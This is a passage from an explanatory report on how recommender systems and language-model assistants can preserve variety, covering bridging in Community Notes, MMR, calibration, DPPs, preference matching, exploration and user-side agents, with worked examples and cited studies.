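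Maximising clicks is a designer's choice as well, so leaving a feed alone doesn't make it neutral. Vendrov and Nixon suggest sending users a monthly summary of how they spent their time and letting them set the mix they want. This would leave the decision to users, provided enough of them set a mix.

### Approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking makes these questions harder because it deliberately favours broadly acceptable items. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Systems that pursue it usually rank items by diverse approval, meaning approval from groups that normally disagree.

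The simplest rule is max-min agreement, which ranks items by their approval in whichever group likes them least. In the film example, the comedy scores 0.75 and the other three films score 0.20 each. The comedy would still win if its approval were only 0.21 in each group, even though its average approval would then be by far the lowest. The rule is a poor way to choose a film, but it makes more sense for drafting a joint statement. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes using it with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

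The largest test of bridging is Community Notes, the system through which users of X add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. It originally used majority rule. As Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe, it switched in March 2022 to requiring agreement between people with different points of view. According to Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, the core of the system models user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

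$$r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u \cdot g_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $h_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $f_u \cdot g_n$ is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining part, $i_n$, is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint, and X shows the note if $i_n$ reaches 0.4.

Suppose 90 raters lean one way and 10 lean the other. All 90 find note A helpful and none of the 10 do, while 70% of each side find note B helpful. Majority rule favours A by 90% to 70%. In the model, if $f_u$ is 1 for one side and −1 for the other, and $\mu$ is 0.2, then note A has $i_n = 0.3$ and note B has $i_n = 0.5$, ignoring differences in raters' generosity and the penalty that shrinks the estimates. Only B appears.

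This is a shared choice, because everyone who sees the post gets the same note. A note that only one side finds helpful might do little to inform the other. But notes are also meant to correct false claims, and agreement is only a proxy for accuracy. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging may neglect claims that are checkable but contentious. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that X displays around 10% of notes, a share that is falling, and that displaying a note can itself polarise later ratings, causing some notes to disappear. We can't tell from the low share how many of the hidden notes were wrong and how many were merely divisive.

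Bridging also depends on raters giving their own opinions. In September 2022 the platform began scoring raters on whether they agreed with the final verdict on each note, and new users needed a high enough score to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters aligned with the minority viewpoint then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 users who were active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers think that people in the minority were conforming to protect their scores. If so, the system produced some of the agreement it now detects. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it compares two periods and Elon Musk bought the platform in October 2022. But raters who were active before the change shifted more than those who joined afterwards, which supports the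 researchers' explanation.

The case for bridging is weaker in a personal feed, since each person can see different posts. One of the five alternatives that Stray and colleagues tested replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable. Across all five alternatives, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, but this one's effect was not statistically significant by itself. It was also the only one that seemed to reduce time on X. It relied on a model's guesses about what both sides would like, so using approval measured from people on both sides might have worked better.

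Ovadya and Thorburn say that bridging should not mean moving everyone to a uniform centre, and they describe ways it could go wrong. Promoting puppy videos would increase diverse approval without improving political discussion, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Some conflict drives social change, and a ranking that favours agreement could slow that change. People on the left and right may also share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and posts that express it could then score well on diverse approval.

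## Which designs keep variety, and what does each cost?

Designers can protect variety by reordering the list before users see it, changing what the system learns to maximise, finding out more about each user, or letting users decide. Reordering has the most evidence from live services, but its results range from higher engagement on YouTube to the loss of more than a third of clicks in a French government app. Finding out more about users can increase both variety and approval, though the service usually has to give up some approval first.

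### Maximal marginal relevance

A system that scores items one at a time can easily fill a list with near-copies of its best item. Goldstein and Carbonell described this problem for text search in *Summarization* in 1998. A reporter who searches for airline disasters first finds more than thirty articles about the crash of TWA Flight 800. They are all relevant, but the reporter may give up before reaching a second disaster.

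Their remedy, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), builds the list one item at a time. The most relevant item goes first. The system then scores each remaining item by its relevance and its similarity to the items already on the list, adds the item with the highest score, and repeats this until the list is full. If $S$ is the set of items chosen so far, the score of item $i$ is

$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(i) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S}\text{sim}(i,j).$$

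At $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary ranking by relevance, and at $\lambda = 0$ only dissimilarity counts. A recommender can use predicted approval as the relevance score.

Suppose a service has two slots and three films. A western with a predicted approval of 0.90 takes the first slot. The table compares the other two films for the second slot.

| | Predicted approval | Similarity to the first western | Score at λ = 0.9 | Score at λ = 0.7 |
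|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another western | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.685 | 0.355 |
| Documentary | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.390 |

The recommender picks the documentary over the second western when $\lambda$ is below about 0.74. Average approval for the two films then falls from 0.875 to 0.75. If reactions to the films are independent, the chance that the user likes at least one of them also falls, from 98.5% to 96%. But if everyone who dislikes the first western also dislikes the second, the chance that the user likes at least one of the two westerns is only 90%, and the documentary is the better choice.

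Goldstein and Carbonell tried MMR on five undergraduates, who did nine search tasks using both MMR and ordinary ranking. When the students could choose a method for a final task, four chose MMR, while the fifth preferred ordinary ranking because it grouped similar stories together. The researchers suggest starting with $\lambda$ at about 0.3 to survey a subject and raising it to about 0.7 once the user knows what to look for.

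MMR penalises an item only for its similarity to the closest item on the list, so a fifth western gets no larger a penalty than a second. In *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation*, Réda (2026) criticises MMR for comparing items only in pairs and notes that researchers have no agreed measure of the trade-off between quality and diversity. Designers therefore have no standard way to choose $\lambda$.

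### Instagram's version

Meta's *Instagram diversified notifications* (2020) describes several simple rules for Instagram's recommendations, such as drawing posts from different authors and subjects and mixing photos with videos. The company uses surveys and diary studies to learn how much repetition people tolerate. It also trains models to avoid posts that would make people press "not interested".

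Five years later, Instagram applied a relative of MMR to notifications. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that models trained on engagement could keep notifying people about the same friend or the same kind of post. The new system compares each possible notification $c$ with those it recently sent to the user, and multiplies the relevance score by

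$$D(c) = \prod_i \bigl(1 - w_i\,p_i(c)\bigr).$$

In the basic version, $p_i(c)$ is 1 if the notification is too similar to a recent one in respect $i$, such as its author or type, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the weight is 0.4 for a repeated author and 0.2 for a repeated type. If the user has just received a notification about a friend's story, another story from that friend repeats both, so its score falls from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144. A reel from somebody else with a score of 0.20 would now rank above it.

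This design keeps one person's notifications varied over time because it takes earlier ones into account. Meta says it significantly reduced the number of notifications and raised the share that people clicked, but gives no figures. The click rate could have risen even if users didn't care about variety, because the penalties push some weak notifications below Instagram's quality threshold, so they aren't sent.

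### Calibration

MMR rewards any dissimilar item, even one from a genre the user has never shown interest in. Calibration takes its target from the user's history instead. In Steck's *Calibrated Recommendations*, a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list with about 70% romances.

Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, summarise the procedure. The system fills the list one slot at a time, each time adding the item with the highest value of

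$$(1-\lambda)\,s(u,i) + \lambda\,\text{cal}(i,S),$$

where $s(u,i)$ is the item's relevance to the user and $\text{cal}(i,S)$ is how well the list would match the user's mix of interests with that item added. Steck measured the mismatch between the two mixes by their KL divergence, with a small adjustment that keeps it finite when a genre is missing from the list.

Suppose the 70:30 user would approve of each romance with probability 0.7 and each action film with probability 0.3, and the system chooses the list of ten that maximises $(1-\lambda)$ times the expected approvals minus $\lambda$ times the mismatch. The table shows how large $\lambda$ has to be before each list becomes the best one.

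| Romances and action films | Mismatch | Expected approvals | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.13 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 0.29 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.03 | 6.2 | 0.77 |
| 7 and 3 | 0 | 5.8 | 0.94 |

Each action film lowers expected approvals by 0.4, but the first removes most of the mismatch and the third removes hardly any. A moderate $\lambda$ therefore stops the system from dropping a lesser interest completely, while an exact match requires a $\lambda$ close to 1.

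Filling the slots one at a time doesn't always produce the best list. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) notes that, for natural measures of similarity, this procedure guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible match. *ExCalibR* (2023) reports that solving the problem exactly gives much better trade-offs between calibration and relevance. Even an exact solution can't match every mix of interests in a short list. A user whose interests split 60:30:10 would need one and a half items from the second genre in a list of five.

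Calibration can't introduce anyone to a genre that is missing from their history. If an earlier recommender narrowed what somebody watched, calibration will preserve the narrower mix. It also doesn't guarantee variety across people, because the system can give the same seven romances and three action films to every user whose history is 70% romance and 30% action.

### Determinantal point processes

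A determinantal point process (DPP) draws a random set of items in which similar items seldom appear together. Each item has a quality score $q_i$, such as the chance that the user will click on it, and a vector $\phi_i$ of length 1 that represents its content. The similarity of two items is the inner product of their vectors. The method builds a matrix with entries

$$L_{ij} = q_i\,q_j\,\phi_i \cdot \phi_j,$$

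and the probability of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to that set. For two items with similarity $s$, the determinant is $q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - s^2)$. It grows with the quality of the items and falls to zero if they are identical.

Suppose the only candidates are the two westerns and the documentary from the MMR example, and the documentary's similarity to each western is 0.10. A DPP that draws two of them picks both westerns 28% of the time, the documentary and the better western 38% of the time, and the documentary and the other western 34% of the time.

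The determinant also accounts for the whole set. Suppose a list already has a horror film and a comedy with a similarity of zero, and the next candidate is a horror comedy with a similarity of 0.7 to each. MMR penalises it only for its highest similarity, 0.7. In a DPP, the determinant for the three films, leaving quality aside, is only $1 - 2 \times 0.7^2 = 0.02$, because the first two films already cover nearly everything in the third. An equally good film unrelated to either would be 50 times as likely to complete the set. Favouring the unrelated film may be a mistake for someone who likes both genres and would enjoy the horror comedy most.

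Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) report in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* that reordering YouTube's recommendations with a determinantal point process substantially increased engagement in both the short and the long term. In this case, adding variety seems not to have reduced the measure the company cared about.

*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes another method that YouTube tested, based on what the user might want at that moment. The system starts with a probability for each possible intent, picks an item for the first position, updates the probabilities and picks the next item. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a user wants romance and a 30% chance that they want action, and a film of the right genre appeals to them half the time. If one romance doesn't appeal, the probability that they want romance falls to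 54%. After two, it falls to 37%, so the third position should go to an action film. In live experiments, the method raised the number of people who used YouTube each day. This is better evidence that people valued the change than a rise in clicks would be, although habit also brings people back.

### A live test that lost clicks

The pass Culture is a French government app that gives young people credit to spend on cultural activities. Most bookings are for books and cinema, but the programme is also meant to help users discover theatre, dance and museums. In *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) tested whether a DPP could help with this. The app's recommender first retrieves 1,000 items for each user. The DPP then draws 60 of them, which the app ranks by popularity.

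The researchers ran the test for ten days on about 400,000 users. One version of the DPP used a personalised quality score, and another gave every item the same score. The researchers also rated each recommendation's novelty from 0 to 6.5 according to how much it differed from the user's past activities. A new category, for instance, was worth 2.5 points.

| | Click rate | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|
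| No DPP | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| DPP with personalised quality | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| DPP with equal quality | 0.29% | 3.59 |

With personalised quality, novelty rose by 12% and the click rate fell by 37%. Showing people unfamiliar activities helps the programme only if they take an interest. If users were equally likely to click on familiar and unfamiliar recommendations, the total novelty of their clicks would have fallen by about 29%. Ten days is also too short to show whether anyone took up theatre.

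Variety may not account for all the lost clicks, as some could come from dropping popular items. Without the DPP, the final popularity ranking could apparently include any of the 1,000 candidates, whereas the other versions could rank only the 60 items the DPP had drawn. Ibrahim and colleagues also drew sets at random, while YouTube, by their account, added one item at a time to make the determinant as large as possible. Random draws produce data on a wider range of items, but they include weaker ones more often. The researchers plan to give quality more weight.

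### Matching the split of opinion

Reordering can't help an assistant that names a single film, because there is no list to reorder. Any variety in its answers has to come from how its developers train it or from what it knows about the user.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose training a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose 51% of raters prefer that a model suggest coffee and 49% prefer that it suggest tea. An accurate reward model scores coffee higher by $\ln(51/49)$, or about 0.04. A model that maximises this reward suggests coffee every time, instead of 51% of the time.

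Their method, preference matching, rewards an answer more if the model seldom gives it. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $r_i$ its reward, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(r_i - \ln p_i).$$

The added term is the entropy of the model's answers. The best solution is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

which in the example is exactly 51% coffee and 49% tea. The weight on the entropy matters. With a tenth of the weight, the model would suggest coffee 60% of the time, and with a hundredth, 98%.

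The usual KL penalty doesn't have this effect, because it pulls the model towards the reference policy. If the reference model suggested coffee 99% of the time, the best solution at $\beta = 1$ would also suggest coffee about 99% of the time, even though people are almost evenly divided.

Preference matching picks answers at random in proportion to their popularity, so some people don't get the one they prefer. If 51 of 100 people want coffee, a model that always suggests coffee pleases 51 of them, while one that matches the split pleases 50.02 on average, since $0.51^2 + 0.49^2 = 0.5002$. That loss is trivial, but with a 75:25 split, matching pleases only 62.5% of people, compared with 75% for always giving the majority's answer. Asking people what they want could please all of them in both cases.

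The method makes more sense when the answers are supposed to represent a population. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. It needs to know whether its customers are split 90:10 or 20:80, and a model that always gave the majority's answer would not show how they are split.

Applying preference matching to whole texts caused problems, because most possible strings of words are nonsense and the entropy term rewards the model for producing them. In one small model, perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is word by word, rose from about 7 to 2,344. The researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of quality, so they limited the entropy term to answers that were likely enough under the reference model and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

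With that change, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They measured the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. In one of the settings they recommend, the gap was 1.57, compared with 2.23 under ordinary training with $\beta = 1$. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the answers became more than twice as long. But the entropy of the answers, which they use to measure diversity, was 0.79, compared with 1.05 under ordinary training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method matches preferences than that it adds variety.

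### Protecting the worst-off group

Xiao and colleagues cite an argument by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) that one reward model can't represent people whose preferences differ. A developer could instead estimate approval separately for each group and maximise it for whichever group is worst off. If $a_{g,i}$ is group $g$'s approval of item $i$, the system chooses the probabilities $p_i$ to maximise

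$$\min_g \sum_i p_i\,a_{g,i}.$$

This is max-min agreement applied to mixtures instead of single items, and it doesn't always produce variety. In the four-film example, no mixture gives the worst-off group more than the comedy does, so the service would still show everyone the comedy.

The result changes if only 31% of each group approve of the comedy. A service that maximised average approval would then show everyone the crime film. Average approval would be 53.5%, but only 20% of horror fans would approve. A service that protected the worst-off group would instead show the crime film and the romance about 32% of the time each and the horror film 36% of the time. Every group would then approve of 47% of what it saw, which lowers average approval by about six percentage points but more than doubles approval among horror fans.

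The designer has to decide which groups count, and a very small group that is hard to please can strongly influence everyone's recommendations. Once the service can identify horror fans, showing them horror films works better than showing everyone films chosen by lottery.

### Rewarding quality and variety together

Some newer training methods for language models are designed to keep a model from converging on one good answer when several exist. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), which adds a term to GRPO. The term gives each answer in a group a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\alpha$ controls how even the shares are. It penalises the squared difference between each target and the share that the model's own probabilities imply.

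Suppose a group has two equally good answers, and the model's shares for them are 90% and 10%. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so it treats both answers the same and doesn't correct the imbalance. DMPO sets a target of 50% for each answer and trains the model towards it.

The researchers tested DMPO on puzzles such as planning a short route through many cities, which have a huge number of valid solutions but few good ones. DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1% on a measure of how close the solutions came to the best available. Results on mathematics improved by 2.0%. Variety helped quality here, probably because a model that keeps trying different strategies is more likely to find a better one.

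Recommenders might not benefit in the same way. If the reward is average approval, DMPO would give every user the same mixture of films, whatever their tastes. DMPO also works only on answers that appear in the group, so it can't bring back a kind of answer the model has stopped producing. Removing the item mean from a personalised reward, as Li and colleagues did, is more directly useful for variety across people.

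### Deliberate exploration

Exploration means showing some items to learn about them or about the user, even though other items have higher predicted approval. In a post, Meta explains the need for it with an urn that contains one red marble for action films and one grey marble for comedies. A viewer draws a marble, watches a film of that genre, and returns the marble with another of the same colour. The final mix depends heavily on the first few draws, which are random. Every final mix is equally likely, so one colour ends up with more than 90% of the marbles only a fifth of the time, although Meta claims that one colour eventually dominates.

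If the viewer adds a marble of the opposite colour instead, the urn always approaches an even split. That guarantees variety but ignores what the viewer likes, so Meta looks for a compromise.

One option is the epsilon-greedy method, which usually shows the item with the highest predicted approval but occasionally shows another at random. Meta picks the alternative from items similar to the user's usual choices, which limits the loss of approval. In the example of the four films, showing one of the other three at random 5% of the time would lower average approval from 0.75 to about 0.736.

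Another option is to favour items about which the system has little evidence. In its standard form, the upper confidence bound method ranks items by

$$\hat a_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the item's approval rate so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has shown it, and $N$ is the total number of showings. The two documentaries in the feedback-loop example had approval rates of 56 out of 110 and 4 out of 10. Their scores are 0.80 and 1.38, so the service would show the second documentary again and discover that people like it as much as the first. Exploration of this kind stops by itself, because the bonus shrinks as the evidence builds up.

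The benefits of exploration are hard to measure. A service might explore with half of its users and compare them with the other half. If both halves share one model, both benefit from the exploration but only the first half experiences its drawbacks, so the comparison makes exploration look worse than it is. To avoid this, a service can divide its items as well as its users, so that the data from exploration improves recommendations only for the users who provided it.

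Shaped's *Is the key to unlocking better user experiences in recommender systems found in exploration?* discusses Google DeepMind research on this problem. According to Shaped, exploration widens the range of content a recommender can draw on and breaks the closed feedback loop, which can make recommendations more varied and engaging. Shaped sells recommendation technology, so its summary is weaker evidence than the experiments.

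Exploration isn't a complete safeguard, because creators who adapt to their audiences can still become alike when the platform gives everyone some random exposure.

### Asking before recommending

A service can often learn more from one question than from several recommendations. If it asks the 100 people in the film example whether they prefer crime, romance or horror, and they all answer correctly, average approval rises from 0.75 to 0.95.

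Asking people only whether they are crime fans would raise average approval to 0.83, since the service would show crime films to the 40 people who said yes and the comedy to the rest. Asking only about horror would raise it less, to 0.80.

Questions also have a drawback, because some people will leave instead of answering. If each departure counts as a failed recommendation, the three-way question is worth asking if at most about 21% of people leave. The benefit lasts for many evenings if the service remembers the answer, so it is better to ask a new subscriber than somebody who will visit once.

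People may also describe their tastes wrongly. If those who do are equally likely to name either of the other genres, more than about 72% of people must answer correctly for always following the answers to work better than showing everyone the comedy. A service can reduce this risk by treating each answer as evidence of a person's taste and updating its estimate when they skip the films they asked for.

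Assistants can easily ask users about their tastes, because a question fits naturally into a conversation. Matz and colleagues found that their agent chose films that were far less popular when it had a profile of the user, which suggests that the answers could make a large difference. An assistant that doesn't ask can instead offer several different films, as verbalized sampling encourages, and let the user choose.

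### Settings and agents on the user's side

Platforms can also let users decide how much variety they want. In Slokom and Bellogin's small trial, people could switch to a more varied mode, and LessWrong's readers could switch its recommendations off. A setting like this changes nothing for people who are happy with their recommendations, but it won't help those who never find it or don't realise that their feed has narrowed.

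A user whose platform offers no such setting might get similar control from an AI agent. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) describes an agent that uses the "related items" many sites show on each page. When a user looking at an action film asks for a wider range of genres, the agent reads the titles of the related films and opens the page of a promising one, such as a horror film, in the background to collect more titles. It repeats this several times and then chooses ten films from everything it has found.

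Sato tested the agent offline with 100 users from each of three public datasets, using a conventional recommender in place of the platform's. The agent could open eight extra pages for each list.

| Request | Platform's list | Agent's list |
|---|---|---|
| Films from many genres | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
| Music artists from many genres | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
| Five older and five newer films | 0% of lists | 68% of lists |
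| Five cheaper and five dearer household products | 16% of lists | 64% of lists |

An agent that only reordered the platform's ten items made no difference, because it couldn't add any others. The agent had to estimate genres, dates and prices from names alone, and prices were the hardest to estimate. Opening more pages eventually stopped helping for prices.

These results show that the agent can follow a request for variety, but the tests didn't measure whether people would like the recommendations. Ten random films might also cover many genres. Sato suggests telling the agent to keep only films closely related to the one the user is viewing, which would probably reduce the gain in variety. Opening eight pages for every list also takes time and adds load to the site, though an agent could save related items from pages the user has already visited.

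Agents may not increase variety across people. If millions of users asked the same language model for lesser-known films, it might recommend the same ones to all of them.

### The right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

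This lets people avoid having a platform infer their tastes, but doesn't by itself add variety. A film service that stopped using its knowledge of individual users would go back to showing everyone the comedy. When Zielnicki and colleagues simulated Netflix without personalisation, viewing became much more concentrated.

The effect depends on what replaces the profile. A list of the most popular posts would be the same for everyone. Showing the newest posts from accounts each user follows would preserve differences between people, although someone who follows ten football accounts would still see mostly football.

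### Comparing the designs

The costs in this table come from different measures and services, so they don't give a ranking of the designs.

| Design | Variety it protects | Cost in quality | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal marginal relevance | List variety; in Instagram's version, variety for one person | Lower average approval per item; Meta reports a higher click rate | Study of five users; live at Instagram, without figures |
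| Calibration | List variety, within the user's past interests | Lower average approval per item | Theoretical and offline |
| Determinantal point processes | List variety | Engagement rose on YouTube; clicks fell by 37% on the pass Culture | Live |
| Choosing by possible intents | List variety | None apparent on YouTube, where daily users rose | Live |
| Preference matching | Variety across people, at random | Up to 12.5 percentage points of approval with two options; longer answers | Theoretical; offline tests on language models |
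| Protecting the worst-off group | Variety across people, if there is no good compromise | About six points of average approval in the film example | Theoretical |
| DMPO | Variety among one model's answers | None on puzzles, where quality rose | Offline, not on recommendations |
| Removing the item mean from the reward | Variety across people | Slightly lower accuracy in one of four settings | Offline |
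| Exploration | Variety for one person; evidence on neglected items | Some approval lost at first | Theoretical; second-hand account of Google DeepMind's research |
| Asking a question first | Variety across people | Extra effort; some people may leave | Theoretical |
| A varied mode that users can switch on | List variety | Slightly fewer clicks, possibly by chance | Live, with 22 people |
| An agent on the user's side | List variety | Slower pages; effect on enjoyment unknown | Offline |
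| A feed without profiling | None by itself | Loses the benefit of personalisation | Theoretical; simulation based on Netflix data |
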